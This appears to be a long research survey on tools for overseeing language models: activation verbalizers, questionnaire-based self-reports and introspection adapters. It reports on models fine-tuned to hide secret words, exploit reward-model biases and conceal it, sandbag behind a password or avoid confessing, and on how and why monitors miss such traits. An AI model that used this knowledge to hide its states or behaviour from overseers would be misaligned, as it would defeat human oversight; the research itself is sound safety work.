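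The verbalizers also made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus verbalizer gave the right subject but also named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned the general theme rather than names or details, or if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

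Even so, the descriptions have led to findings that the researchers could confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the verbalizer's text repeatedly referred to that language well before the model wrote a word of it, and almost never to any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that Opus had learned to look for clues to a user's "real" native language. They then found faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. Words like "intends" or "suspects" would be much harder to check this way than "Russian".

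### Trademark or copyright?

A verbalizer's description might be enough to pick out an activation while being wrong about it, just as directions to "the blue house on the corner" will get a visitor to the right house even if it is green. Kevin Denamganaï tested this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B and activations from near the end of real user conversations.

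Denamganaï needed to judge many competing descriptions and used the reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, which is scored by its cosine similarity to the real one. It has advantages over a human overseer because it trained alongside the verbalizer and its output is scored against the real activation, which a person never sees.

The identification test covered 40 conversations. For each, Denamganaï compared the verbalizer's description with eight descriptions of other conversations, and the correct description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

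For the discrimination test, another model rewrote each description to make one claim false while keeping almost everything else the same. A judge model then discarded about half of the rewrites because they hadn't really changed the meaning. Across the 35 conversations that remained, the original description beat the false versions only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

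In one conversation, the original description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the other eight claims alone. On average, such changes made almost no difference to the reconstruction:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| Swap one word mechanically | 0.05° |
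| Make one claim false | 0.06° |
| Paraphrase lightly, keeping every claim | 1.78° |
| Use another conversation's description | 23.86° |

So a true description in different words did far more damage than a false one in nearly the same words. This is partly because the reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22°, and changing one word moves it by only 1.6°, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. If we treat these angles as distances on a flat surface, the error grows to √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06°, an increase of only about 0.06°.

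Training would have rewarded the verbalizer almost equally for writing "trademark" or "copyright", so a person reading the description has little reason to trust whichever word it contains, even if they know the difference.

One weakness is that Denamganaï had to assume the verbalizer's original description was true. If the original claim was false, replacing it with another false claim shouldn't lower the score, and every such case pulls the result towards 50%. The reconstruction might also contain more information than the cosine detects. A small probe trained on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine, but Denamganaï hasn't yet tried the probe on the false rivals.

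The experiment tested one autoencoder, and only on claims that can be checked against the conversation. Someone reading the transcript might get all of them right. Claims about what the model plans or intends, which overseers care about most, remain untested, and the autoencoder could do better or worse on them.

### Two verbalizers for one model

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the training. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5 7B. One started from Claude's usual lists, and the other from lists Claude wrote after being told to make every statement false. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

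The autoencoder with the false start ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. But a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, meaning true of the text. The normal autoencoder's rate was also low, at 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Given a passage about manual resistance exercises that broke off at "exer", the normal verbalizer described rehabilitation marketing and the other described a book. Both correctly quoted the final fragment.

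That fragment may account for much of the score. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of each list, which describes the final token, it still scored 0.67. They used a small, older model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so their figures probably understate what a good verbalizer can do. They report that the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims are plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for names and 24% for details.

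Training removes some kinds of nonsense. In another run, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's lists. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn to use it.

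Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is how the method checks its explanations. They think good interpretability research tests an explanation against something independent of it. In their example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas, replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this test could have shown it. In an autoencoder, the only check during training is a reconstructor that learned alongside the verbalizer.

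Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run independent tests. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the verbalizer's description to refer to a mouse, passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, which did not depend on the reconstructor, they made test scenarios more realistic, and signs of suspicion became rarer.

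Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show some internal state at work, but not that the verbalizer has named it correctly. A state that registers "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to more realistic prompts the same way as a belief about being in a test. This is a serious problem for a common vocabulary, because "suspects a test" could stand for a belief in one model and a reaction to benchmark formatting in another, and both verbalizers would pass the same checks.

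### A private dialect

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that looks like English but uses words with different meanings. Hewitt and colleagues' machine-only synonyms, such as "lack" for a short answer, show that a word can affect a model in ways a human reader wouldn't expect. Such a code would prevent English from serving as a common vocabulary, because each verbalizer and reconstructor pair could have its own.

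Denamganaï expected to find that the pair relied on a code. To test this, Denamganaï had an outside model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reword descriptions from 60 conversations while keeping their meaning. If the pair relied on a code, the new wording should have damaged the reconstruction badly. Damage is how far the reconstruction moves, as a fraction of its distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's description.

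The median paraphrase lost only 0.021 of that distance. Shuffling the original's words lost 0.152, about seven times as much. Denamganaï infers that any private convention concerns word order rather than word choice. But shuffled English also loses much of its ordinary meaning, so the larger loss may not reflect a private convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found only small drops in FVE when they paraphrased descriptions, reordered their bullet points or translated them into French.

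Some paraphrases did much worse than the medians. About 5% lost more than 0.25 of the distance, even though a judge model had confirmed that their meaning was unchanged, and a reader can't tell which ones they are from the text. The outside model and the verbalizer also share their pretraining, so they could share unusual associations. A paraphrase by a person or by a model from another family would be a stricter test, and more relevant to overseers who want to compare families.

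### The text-inversion objection

An activation contains a lot of information about the text so far. A verbalizer could recover the gist of that text and comment on it as any reader might, without describing anything particular to the model. Two verbalizers would then agree whenever their models had processed the same document, and an overseer would learn nothing about the models' states from that agreement.

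There is good evidence that verbalizers do this at least part of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests. Denamganaï cites work by Li and colleagues showing that the transcript alone is enough to solve existing verbalizer benchmarks, and that verbalizers often report their own knowledge rather than the studied model's. Even the perfect score on the identification test requires only a summary that distinguishes one conversation from another.

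Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer text in full. Such a description could still summarise the text, though.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reply. It also uses Taboo models, this time copies of four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, each fine-tuned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The researchers read each copy's activations with the original model's verbalizer, without retraining it. The verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

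They then looked only at positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a model and contained none of the secret words. The verbalizer still named the right copy's word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text could not produce three different answers for the same text. The verbalizer can't have learned the secret words in training either, because it was trained only on the original model.

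An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is less clear on that point. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of its reward system and hide this. Agents with access to a verbalizer discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other methods, according to the website Noqta. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it could have drawn on its own weights as well as the activations.

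The Taboo result shows that verbalizers can report information that isn't in the text, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Fine-tuning a model to hint at one word without saying it probably leaves a stronger and more constant trace in the activations than a passing doubt would.

### Different versions of a model

Overseers often need to compare a model with a later version of itself, and they can use one verbalizer for both. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's released autoencoders reconstruct the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies nearly as well as those of the originals. Only Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested, showed a noticeable drop.

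They also had the verbalizer describe the change directly. They gave both versions of the model the same text, subtracted the original's activation from the copy's at the same token, and passed the difference to the verbalizer. For most of the Taboo models, the verbalizer produced the secret word.

A verbalizer trained on whole activations would not necessarily make sense of a difference, so the researchers tested this by combining activations in the pattern of "king − man + woman", which should give "queen". The verbalizers named the expected word in 80% to 87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The method did less well at detecting broader misbehaviour. It beat a method that uses only the models' text but did worse than the best techniques for comparing versions.

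It might seem better to train a new verbalizer on each version. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, trained oracles on different copies, and asked each oracle for the hidden word. These are the results where the effect was clearest, in copies that gave hints and whose fine-tuning consisted only of Taboo games:

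| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle that should have been best at reading the copy was the worst. A probe could still find the word in that oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle but the oracle didn't report it. One possible reason is that a concept present in every training example never helps the oracle choose between answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The effect was smaller in copies that refused to discuss the secret.

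If this also happens with real models, a verbalizer may miss a model's most persistent traits. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will clear a model because no description incriminates it, and Bersia and Gaintseva's results are a concrete reason to avoid that inference.

### Comparing two models' verbalizers

No study yet seems to have put two models in the same state and compared what their verbalizers write. In the closest experiment, which Denamganaï summarises, Audrey Anurin gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by about 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. For instance, if that training had raised a reconstructor's FVE from 0.35 to 0.70, it would score between 0.49 and 0.63 on the other model's descriptions.

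This suggests that verbalizers write something close to a common language, at least about text. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt", which would suit any model that had read the same prompt. The descriptions also contained many invented quotations. The experiment therefore supports, at most, agreement about a document's topic. It doesn't show that "uncertain" or "suspicious" means the same thing in two models' descriptions.

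A direct comparison between models would need a baseline for how much verbalizers of the same model differ. Zhang and Turner's two verbalizers described the same Qwen activations differently, so a difference between a Qwen description and a Llama one could come from the verbalizers rather than the models. Researchers could train several verbalizers for each model, run them on anchors like those needed to test a map, and check whether descriptions differ more between models than between verbalizers of one model. A shared decoder, as in the *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, would remove only some of this variation.

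Counting how often descriptions mention something is no easier to compare across models than the wording of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues label a transcript as showing suspicion of a test if the description for at least one of 50 sampled tokens mentions it. They call this cut-off arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions. In their blackmail scenario, the verbalizer indicated suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in writing. If one model's verbalizer mentioned tests more readily than another's, the first model would have a higher rate even if both models were equally suspicious.

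### Verbalizers in production

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey explains that the team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

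The compute needed to generate these descriptions limits how widely anyone can use them. An autoencoder may write around 500 tokens for a single activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues show that overseers can often manage with far fewer descriptions. On three of their four datasets, describing 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the chat's structure, kept 95.8% of the success rate achieved by describing every position.

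Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and confirm anything important by another method. An investigator working on a single transcript can do that. But an overseer who records "suspects a test" for one model and compares it with the entry for another company's model would be relying on an individual claim, the part of a description that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust least.

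## What is lost when every model fills in the same form?

Imposing a schema, such as a questionnaire, is the easiest way to get reports in a common form, because the overseer doesn't need access to a model's activations. Outside evaluators can already do this with Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Every model answers the same items on the same scale, so the results always look comparable, but they may not be. Psychologists face the same problem whenever they give one test to two groups of people, and they have long had to check for it.

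### Measurement invariance

Psychologists treat an answer to a questionnaire as a mixture of the trait they want to measure and other influences. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use the standard equation for one item:

response = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else. A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to.

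Suppose three models rate the statement "I hold back when a request is ambiguous" from 1 to 5. Their true caution runs from 0 to 4, and there is no error:

| Model | Intercept | Loading | True caution | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each rate their own caution as 3 on the same form. A is much more cautious than B, but B tends to give higher ratings. C answers 3 however cautious it is. The form records all three as equally cautious.

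A and B have the same loading, a weaker property known as metric invariance. This lets an overseer compare changes in their caution but not levels. If an update raises either model's rating by half a point, its caution has risen by one. C's ratings carry no information about its caution.

The same item can also measure different traits in different models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model and refusal policy in another. Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

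Researchers usually test for invariance by estimating the intercepts and loadings from many respondents in each group. An overseer comparing one Claude model with one GPT model has only one respondent per group, so they would need to vary the state within each model, for example with questions that are easy or hard for it, and see how its ratings change.

### Response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the item is about. They gave 56 models 29 instruments on personality and risk-taking, and compared the results with those of large human samples.

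Their method needs items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Here is how two models might answer on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint:

| Model | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4 | 2 |
| Neither anxious nor calm, biased upwards by 1 | 4 | 4 |

A form with only the first item can't distinguish these models. With both items, half the difference between the answers gives the model's distance from the midpoint in anxiety (1 for the first model and 0 for the second). Subtracting 3 from the average of the answers gives the bias (0 for the first model and 1 for the second).

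In people, average answers to the two kinds of item had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits, because people who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. In models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. Under Meyer and colleagues' equation, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

(1 + correlation) / 2

which works out at 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

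These shares describe differences between models, so even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining differences if post-training had given every model much the same personality. But the bias was also large in absolute terms. Its average size, across the instruments that allowed the comparison, was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the ten proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones. Among open models, larger ones were not significantly less biased.

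The bias also undermines a common check on questionnaires, whether the items agree with one another. Cronbach's alpha summarises this agreement, and values near 1 usually count as evidence that the items measure one thing. Alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, but on balanced instruments agreement between items fell to about zero and alpha turned negative. Five of the models gave the same number to every personality item, which would look like perfect consistency on a form without reversed items. An overseer who chose items for their consistency would therefore tend to choose the form that best hides the bias.

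Reversed items don't reveal every distortion. A model that answers in whatever way looks best will agree that it stays calm and deny that it worries, just as a calm model would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports that this tendency shifted GPT-4's answers by 1.20 human standard deviations, and that reversing all the questions reduced the shift but didn't remove it.

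Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measure the tendency by giving a model the same questionnaire twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to make itself look good, and computing the standardised difference between the two scores. A small difference is hard to interpret, because a model whose "honest" answers were already as flattering as possible would also produce one.

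### Same accuracy, different self-ratings

Models can also give stable answers while understanding the items differently. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire written for humans about coping with difficulties. The models rated each of its ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort", from 1 to 4, for a total between 10 and 40.

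In one condition, all ten models answered three maths questions correctly before filling in the form, but their totals on the form ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. Chance explains little of this spread, because 95% of the item ratings in the study were identical across three repeats.

The models' reasons for their ratings help to explain the differences. Without any task beforehand, Qwen3 30B rejected the idea of "effort" as inapplicable to it and gave every statement the lowest rating, for a total of 10. GPT-5 took effort to mean its capacity to process and solve problems, and its total was 27. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that Qwen had no confidence in its abilities, when it had rejected the premise of the question. After the maths questions, Qwen's total rose to 30.

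The statements cover coping in general, so the totals could differ without being wrong, even though every model solved three easy problems. All ten statements are also worded in the same direction, so response bias could account for some of the spread. Either way, Jackson and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect how a model communicates more than how well it performs.

### A questionnaire written for models

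Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop borrowing human tests and develop tests for AI systems from scratch. Researchers would define traits that make sense for models, write items for those traits, fit the item equation to models' answers, and check that the scores predict behaviour.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, followed much of this procedure. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. There were 240 direct statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. The wording avoided feelings, using phrases such as "I tend to" instead of "I feel". Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

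Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together across models. It produced five factors from 100 of the direct items. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, and the factors from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15.

To compare the self-reports with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five traits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all of them, except those from their own developers' models. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

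| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
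| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' own reports barely matched what people saw. A form can therefore be reliable without being valid. Model C in the earlier example would be perfectly reliable because it always answers 3.

The guardedness result should worry overseers most, because caution is close to what they want a form to measure. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above. Noise in people's ratings is a poor explanation for the mismatch, because those ratings were more reliable on guardedness than on any other factor.

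Verbosity is the partial exception. Models' self-reports of it correlated with people's ratings at 0.40. Those ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect self-report would be expected to correlate with them at no more than about √0.31 ≈ 0.56, and 0.40 is 71% of that. But the correlation's confidence interval includes zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). The verbosity factor also had few reversed items and changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's models.

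With only 25 models, the study could easily miss a modest relationship on a single factor. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. But the upper limit for the average correlation is 0.18, so the self-reports are unlikely to be good predictors overall. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that models' predictions about themselves are largely generic. Writing the items for models addresses the objection that human vocabulary doesn't fit them, but the scores still have to pass the last of Sühr and colleagues' checks.

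### When self-reports do predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies asked questions that were too broad. Even in people, personality traits predict specific acts only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The paper instead uses the Theory of Planned Behavior, a framework from psychology in which each item refers to one act in one situation. Before a card game, for example, the model rates a statement about its intention to flip cards carefully in that game.

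One study tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between self-report and behaviour averaged 0.40 for the first three, comparable to the figure for people. It was highest for honesty (0.67) and lowest for risk-taking (0.22). The Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, predicted almost nothing under the same conditions.

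For implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a negative relation because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. That may be right, but an overseer who took the form at face value would wrongly expect those models to give less stereotyped answers.

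The shared conversation matters because a model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. When the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the relation between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. It held up better for implicit bias and honesty, where the behaviour depends less on the immediate prompt. In deployment, a model's context rarely includes its completed questionnaire, so separate conversations are the more realistic test.

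These correlations also come from about 54 variations of the settings and prompt within each model, whereas Contreras compared different models. Positive correlations within most models therefore don't make scores comparable between them. The average correlation in the shared conversation was +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a higher score went with more of the reported behaviour in Haiku and less of it in Sonnet. This is a clear failure of invariance between two models from the same family.

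### Rating an internal state from 0 to 9

All these studies compare models' answers on the form with their behaviour. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) instead compared numeric self-ratings with activations, and got a more encouraging result.

Martorell generated 40 ten-turn conversations on everyday topics, mainly with Llama 3.2 3B, and after each turn asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. Probes for the same four concepts independently measured the model's activations before the question was asked.

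The ratings that the model actually wrote contained little information. It used only 1.1 to 3.9 different numbers on average, depending on the concept. Martorell therefore calculated an expected rating from the probability that the model assigned to each digit:

expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If a model gives 7 a probability of 90% and 8 a probability of 10%, its expected rating is 7.1. If the probabilities shift to 55% and 45%, the expected rating rises to 7.45, but a model that always writes the most likely digit still writes 7.

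The probe reading explained 54% of the variation in these expected ratings for interest, 48% for happiness, 31% for impulsivity and 12% for focus. Random directions explained 3% to 11%. Steering the model along a probe's direction also changed the matching rating as predicted. Martorell concluded that small models can track their own emotive states, and that larger ones sometimes do so better. The best result in Llama 3.1 8B was about 93%, but the findings only partly carried over to models from other families.

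Even so, ratings on the same scale can differ a lot in how informative they are. A form with identical boxes for interest and focus would hide the fact that interest ratings are much more informative about the probed state than focus ratings. How informative a rating is also depends on when the model is asked. Martorell found that between the first turn and the tenth, the share of variation explained rose by 31 percentage points for happiness, 27 for interest and 17 for focus, but fell by 28 for impulsivity.

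The steering result shows that the ratings depend on the activations, but not that the model recognises its state before it answers. Steering towards "happy" could raise a happiness rating directly, just as injecting a "love" vector makes a model say "love". An overseer would also want to know how well someone could predict the ratings by reading only the conversation, since Singh and colleagues found that the input alone was enough to pass some other tests of self-knowledge.

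Overseers who can't see a model's token probabilities can often still estimate its expected rating by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. Only seven of Contreras's 25 models exposed these probabilities, but for those seven, the average of 30 sampled answers matched the expected rating almost perfectly (0.999).

### Effects of the output format

Even the choice between a rating and a scenario can change which models appear most cautious. When Contreras scored direct statements and scenarios on the same behaviours, the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.067. The scenario scores were probably noisier, since each behaviour had only five scenarios but 20 direct statements, though the noise would have to be extreme to hide a strong relationship.

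Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result in *GYROval*. On STONIC, a benchmark of values, the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.037.

The labels on the answer options also affect which answer a model picks. In older experiments that Didenko and colleagues review, LLaMA 30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time on a balanced set of questions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. In the item equation, the models had different intercepts for the same letters. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions an anxiety questionnaire that researchers gave to 12 models with alternate wordings and shuffled options. It was acceptably reliable for only six of them. Swapping the options and averaging the results removes much of this problem, but it doubles the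 queries for a two-option item.

Other changes of format, such as requiring a fixed output format, seem to do less damage than changing the kind of answer the model has to give. Meyer and colleagues varied whether models could see earlier items, whether the scale was reversed, and whether the answer came from constrained text or directly from the probabilities. Consistency depended on reversed items in all ten conditions. In a pilot with three GPT models, Jackson and colleagues found no significant difference between presenting all ten statements at once, one at a time, or each in a new conversation.

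Researchers disagree about how forced choices affect the content of answers. According to Didenko and colleagues, one group found that models' choices become nearly random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural patterns get stronger when models can answer freely, and a third found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent. These studies mostly concern values and opinions. An overseer would need to compare forced and open answers about a state such as uncertainty, with independent evidence of how uncertain the model was.

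Models' rankings may stay stable under some changes that shift their scores. In Didenko and colleagues' own benchmark, 20 models chose between two defensible courses of action in workplace and everyday dilemmas. The models ranked in much the same order across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. That supports comparing ranks within one fixed format, but it doesn't prove that the form measures the right thing, because Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are also stable within a model.

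### What a free-text field would save

A form that requires a number on every line hides the cases where no number makes sense. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) kept those cases as data in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each, and recorded "NA" whenever retries failed to produce a valid answer.

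The overall NA rate was 13.3%, but it ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. Language made a large difference for some models, such as Kimi K2, whose rate was 34.1% in English and 6.5% in Chinese. Items about emotional stability and extraversion often went unanswered, while those about dominance or harmful intent rarely did. Forcing an answer to every item would have filled more than a third of DeepSeek's profile with numbers for items it had left unanswered.

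Keeping the NAs creates its own comparability problem. Because the average includes only answered items, DeepSeek's score covers different questions from Gemini's, and the unanswered questions aren't a random sample. "NA" is also ambiguous, since Shao and colleagues note that it can mean the model considers the item inapplicable, refuses to answer, or fails to follow the format.

A free-text field could separate those cases. It would also have preserved Qwen's objection to the word "effort", which the lowest rating on the scale did not record. But a written reason may be a confabulation, and asking for one could change the rating, especially if the model writes the reason first.

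The main drawback of free text is that it brings back the idiolects the form was supposed to remove. Someone has to sort the text into categories before an overseer can compare it across models, and at scale another model will usually do the sorting. Contreras found that self-reports on responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) without correction for multiple tests, and it remained after controlling for length and formatting. Models may share a standard for how a good assistant sounds, so a model that sorts other models' explanations could make them look more accurate than they are.

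Separate boxes for "doesn't apply", "declined" and "can't tell" would keep much of the same information without requiring anyone to interpret prose. Overseers could still include a free-text field for investigating surprising entries, as long as they didn't score it and had people check a sample of any responses a model sorted.

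## Can models be trained to report in one format?

When a model fills in a form, its answers depend on the habits of self-description that post-training happened to produce. Developers could train those habits directly. An overseer who only asks questions can't correct a false answer, but researchers who know the true answer can train the model, or an adapter attached to it, until its reports match. They can set the format in the same training, by writing the example reports themselves or by rewarding replies that follow a template.

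This training depends on knowing whether some reports are true. Researchers can implant a behaviour and train the model to describe it, ask the model to predict what it will do and then measure what it does, or have a second model check the report against the transcript. Reports of a passing doubt or suspicion are much harder to check, so researchers have mostly trained models to report their habits, rule-breaking and the causes of their answers.

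### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted the behaviours themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. Take one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tune many copies of it, each to show a different behaviour. One copy downplays fire risks, for example, and another answers maths questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password. There were 682 copies in eight categories, although the main adapters used six or seven of the categories.
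2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. Attach the same new adapter to each copy in turn, ask a general question about its unusual tendencies, and train the adapter so that each copy gives its own description. The copies' own weights stay fixed.
4. Attach the adapter to copies held back from step 3, have a judge model score the resulting reports from 1 to 10, and train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

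Step 3 shows the adapter only correct reports, so it does little to discourage a fluent description of some other copy's behaviour. Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of reports. The better report in a pair must score at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points less. Training tries to increase

margin = [log p(better) − log p₀(better)] − [log p(worse) − log p₀(worse)]

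where p is the probability the model now gives to a report and p₀ is the probability it gave before this step. The margin grows when the accurate report becomes more likely relative to the invented one.

Every copy has the same adapter and gets the same questions, so if the reports match the copies more often than chance, the differences between reports must come from the copies' own weights. The reports are grounded to that extent. But a match might only be the trained behavior showing up in the report. A copy trained to mention tidal pools at every opportunity might also mention them when describing itself, much as a model injected with "love" finishes its sentence with "love". This explanation is less plausible for a copy that adds errors only when someone asks it to fix spelling.

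Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mainly draws out knowledge the models already have. In Qwen3 14B, a very small adapter at a single layer did 68.9% as well as the full version. They don't claim the reports are introspection in a strict sense.

### How much the adapters reveal

AuditBench is a set of 56 altered models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country's interests. Its developers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model by chatting with it and using one extra tool. The agent then makes ten guesses about the model's behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

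With an introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, a difference of about three of the 56 models. Among competing tools that read a model's internals, such as activation oracles, the best reached 44%.

Larger models learn to report much more accurately. On new behaviours from the trained categories, accuracy rose from 37.7% in Qwen3 0.6B to 77.3% in Qwen3 14B. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories also helped on these behaviours, raising Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. But on AuditBench, the same model's accuracy rose only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and then stopped improving. The highest figures therefore apply to behaviours similar to those in training.

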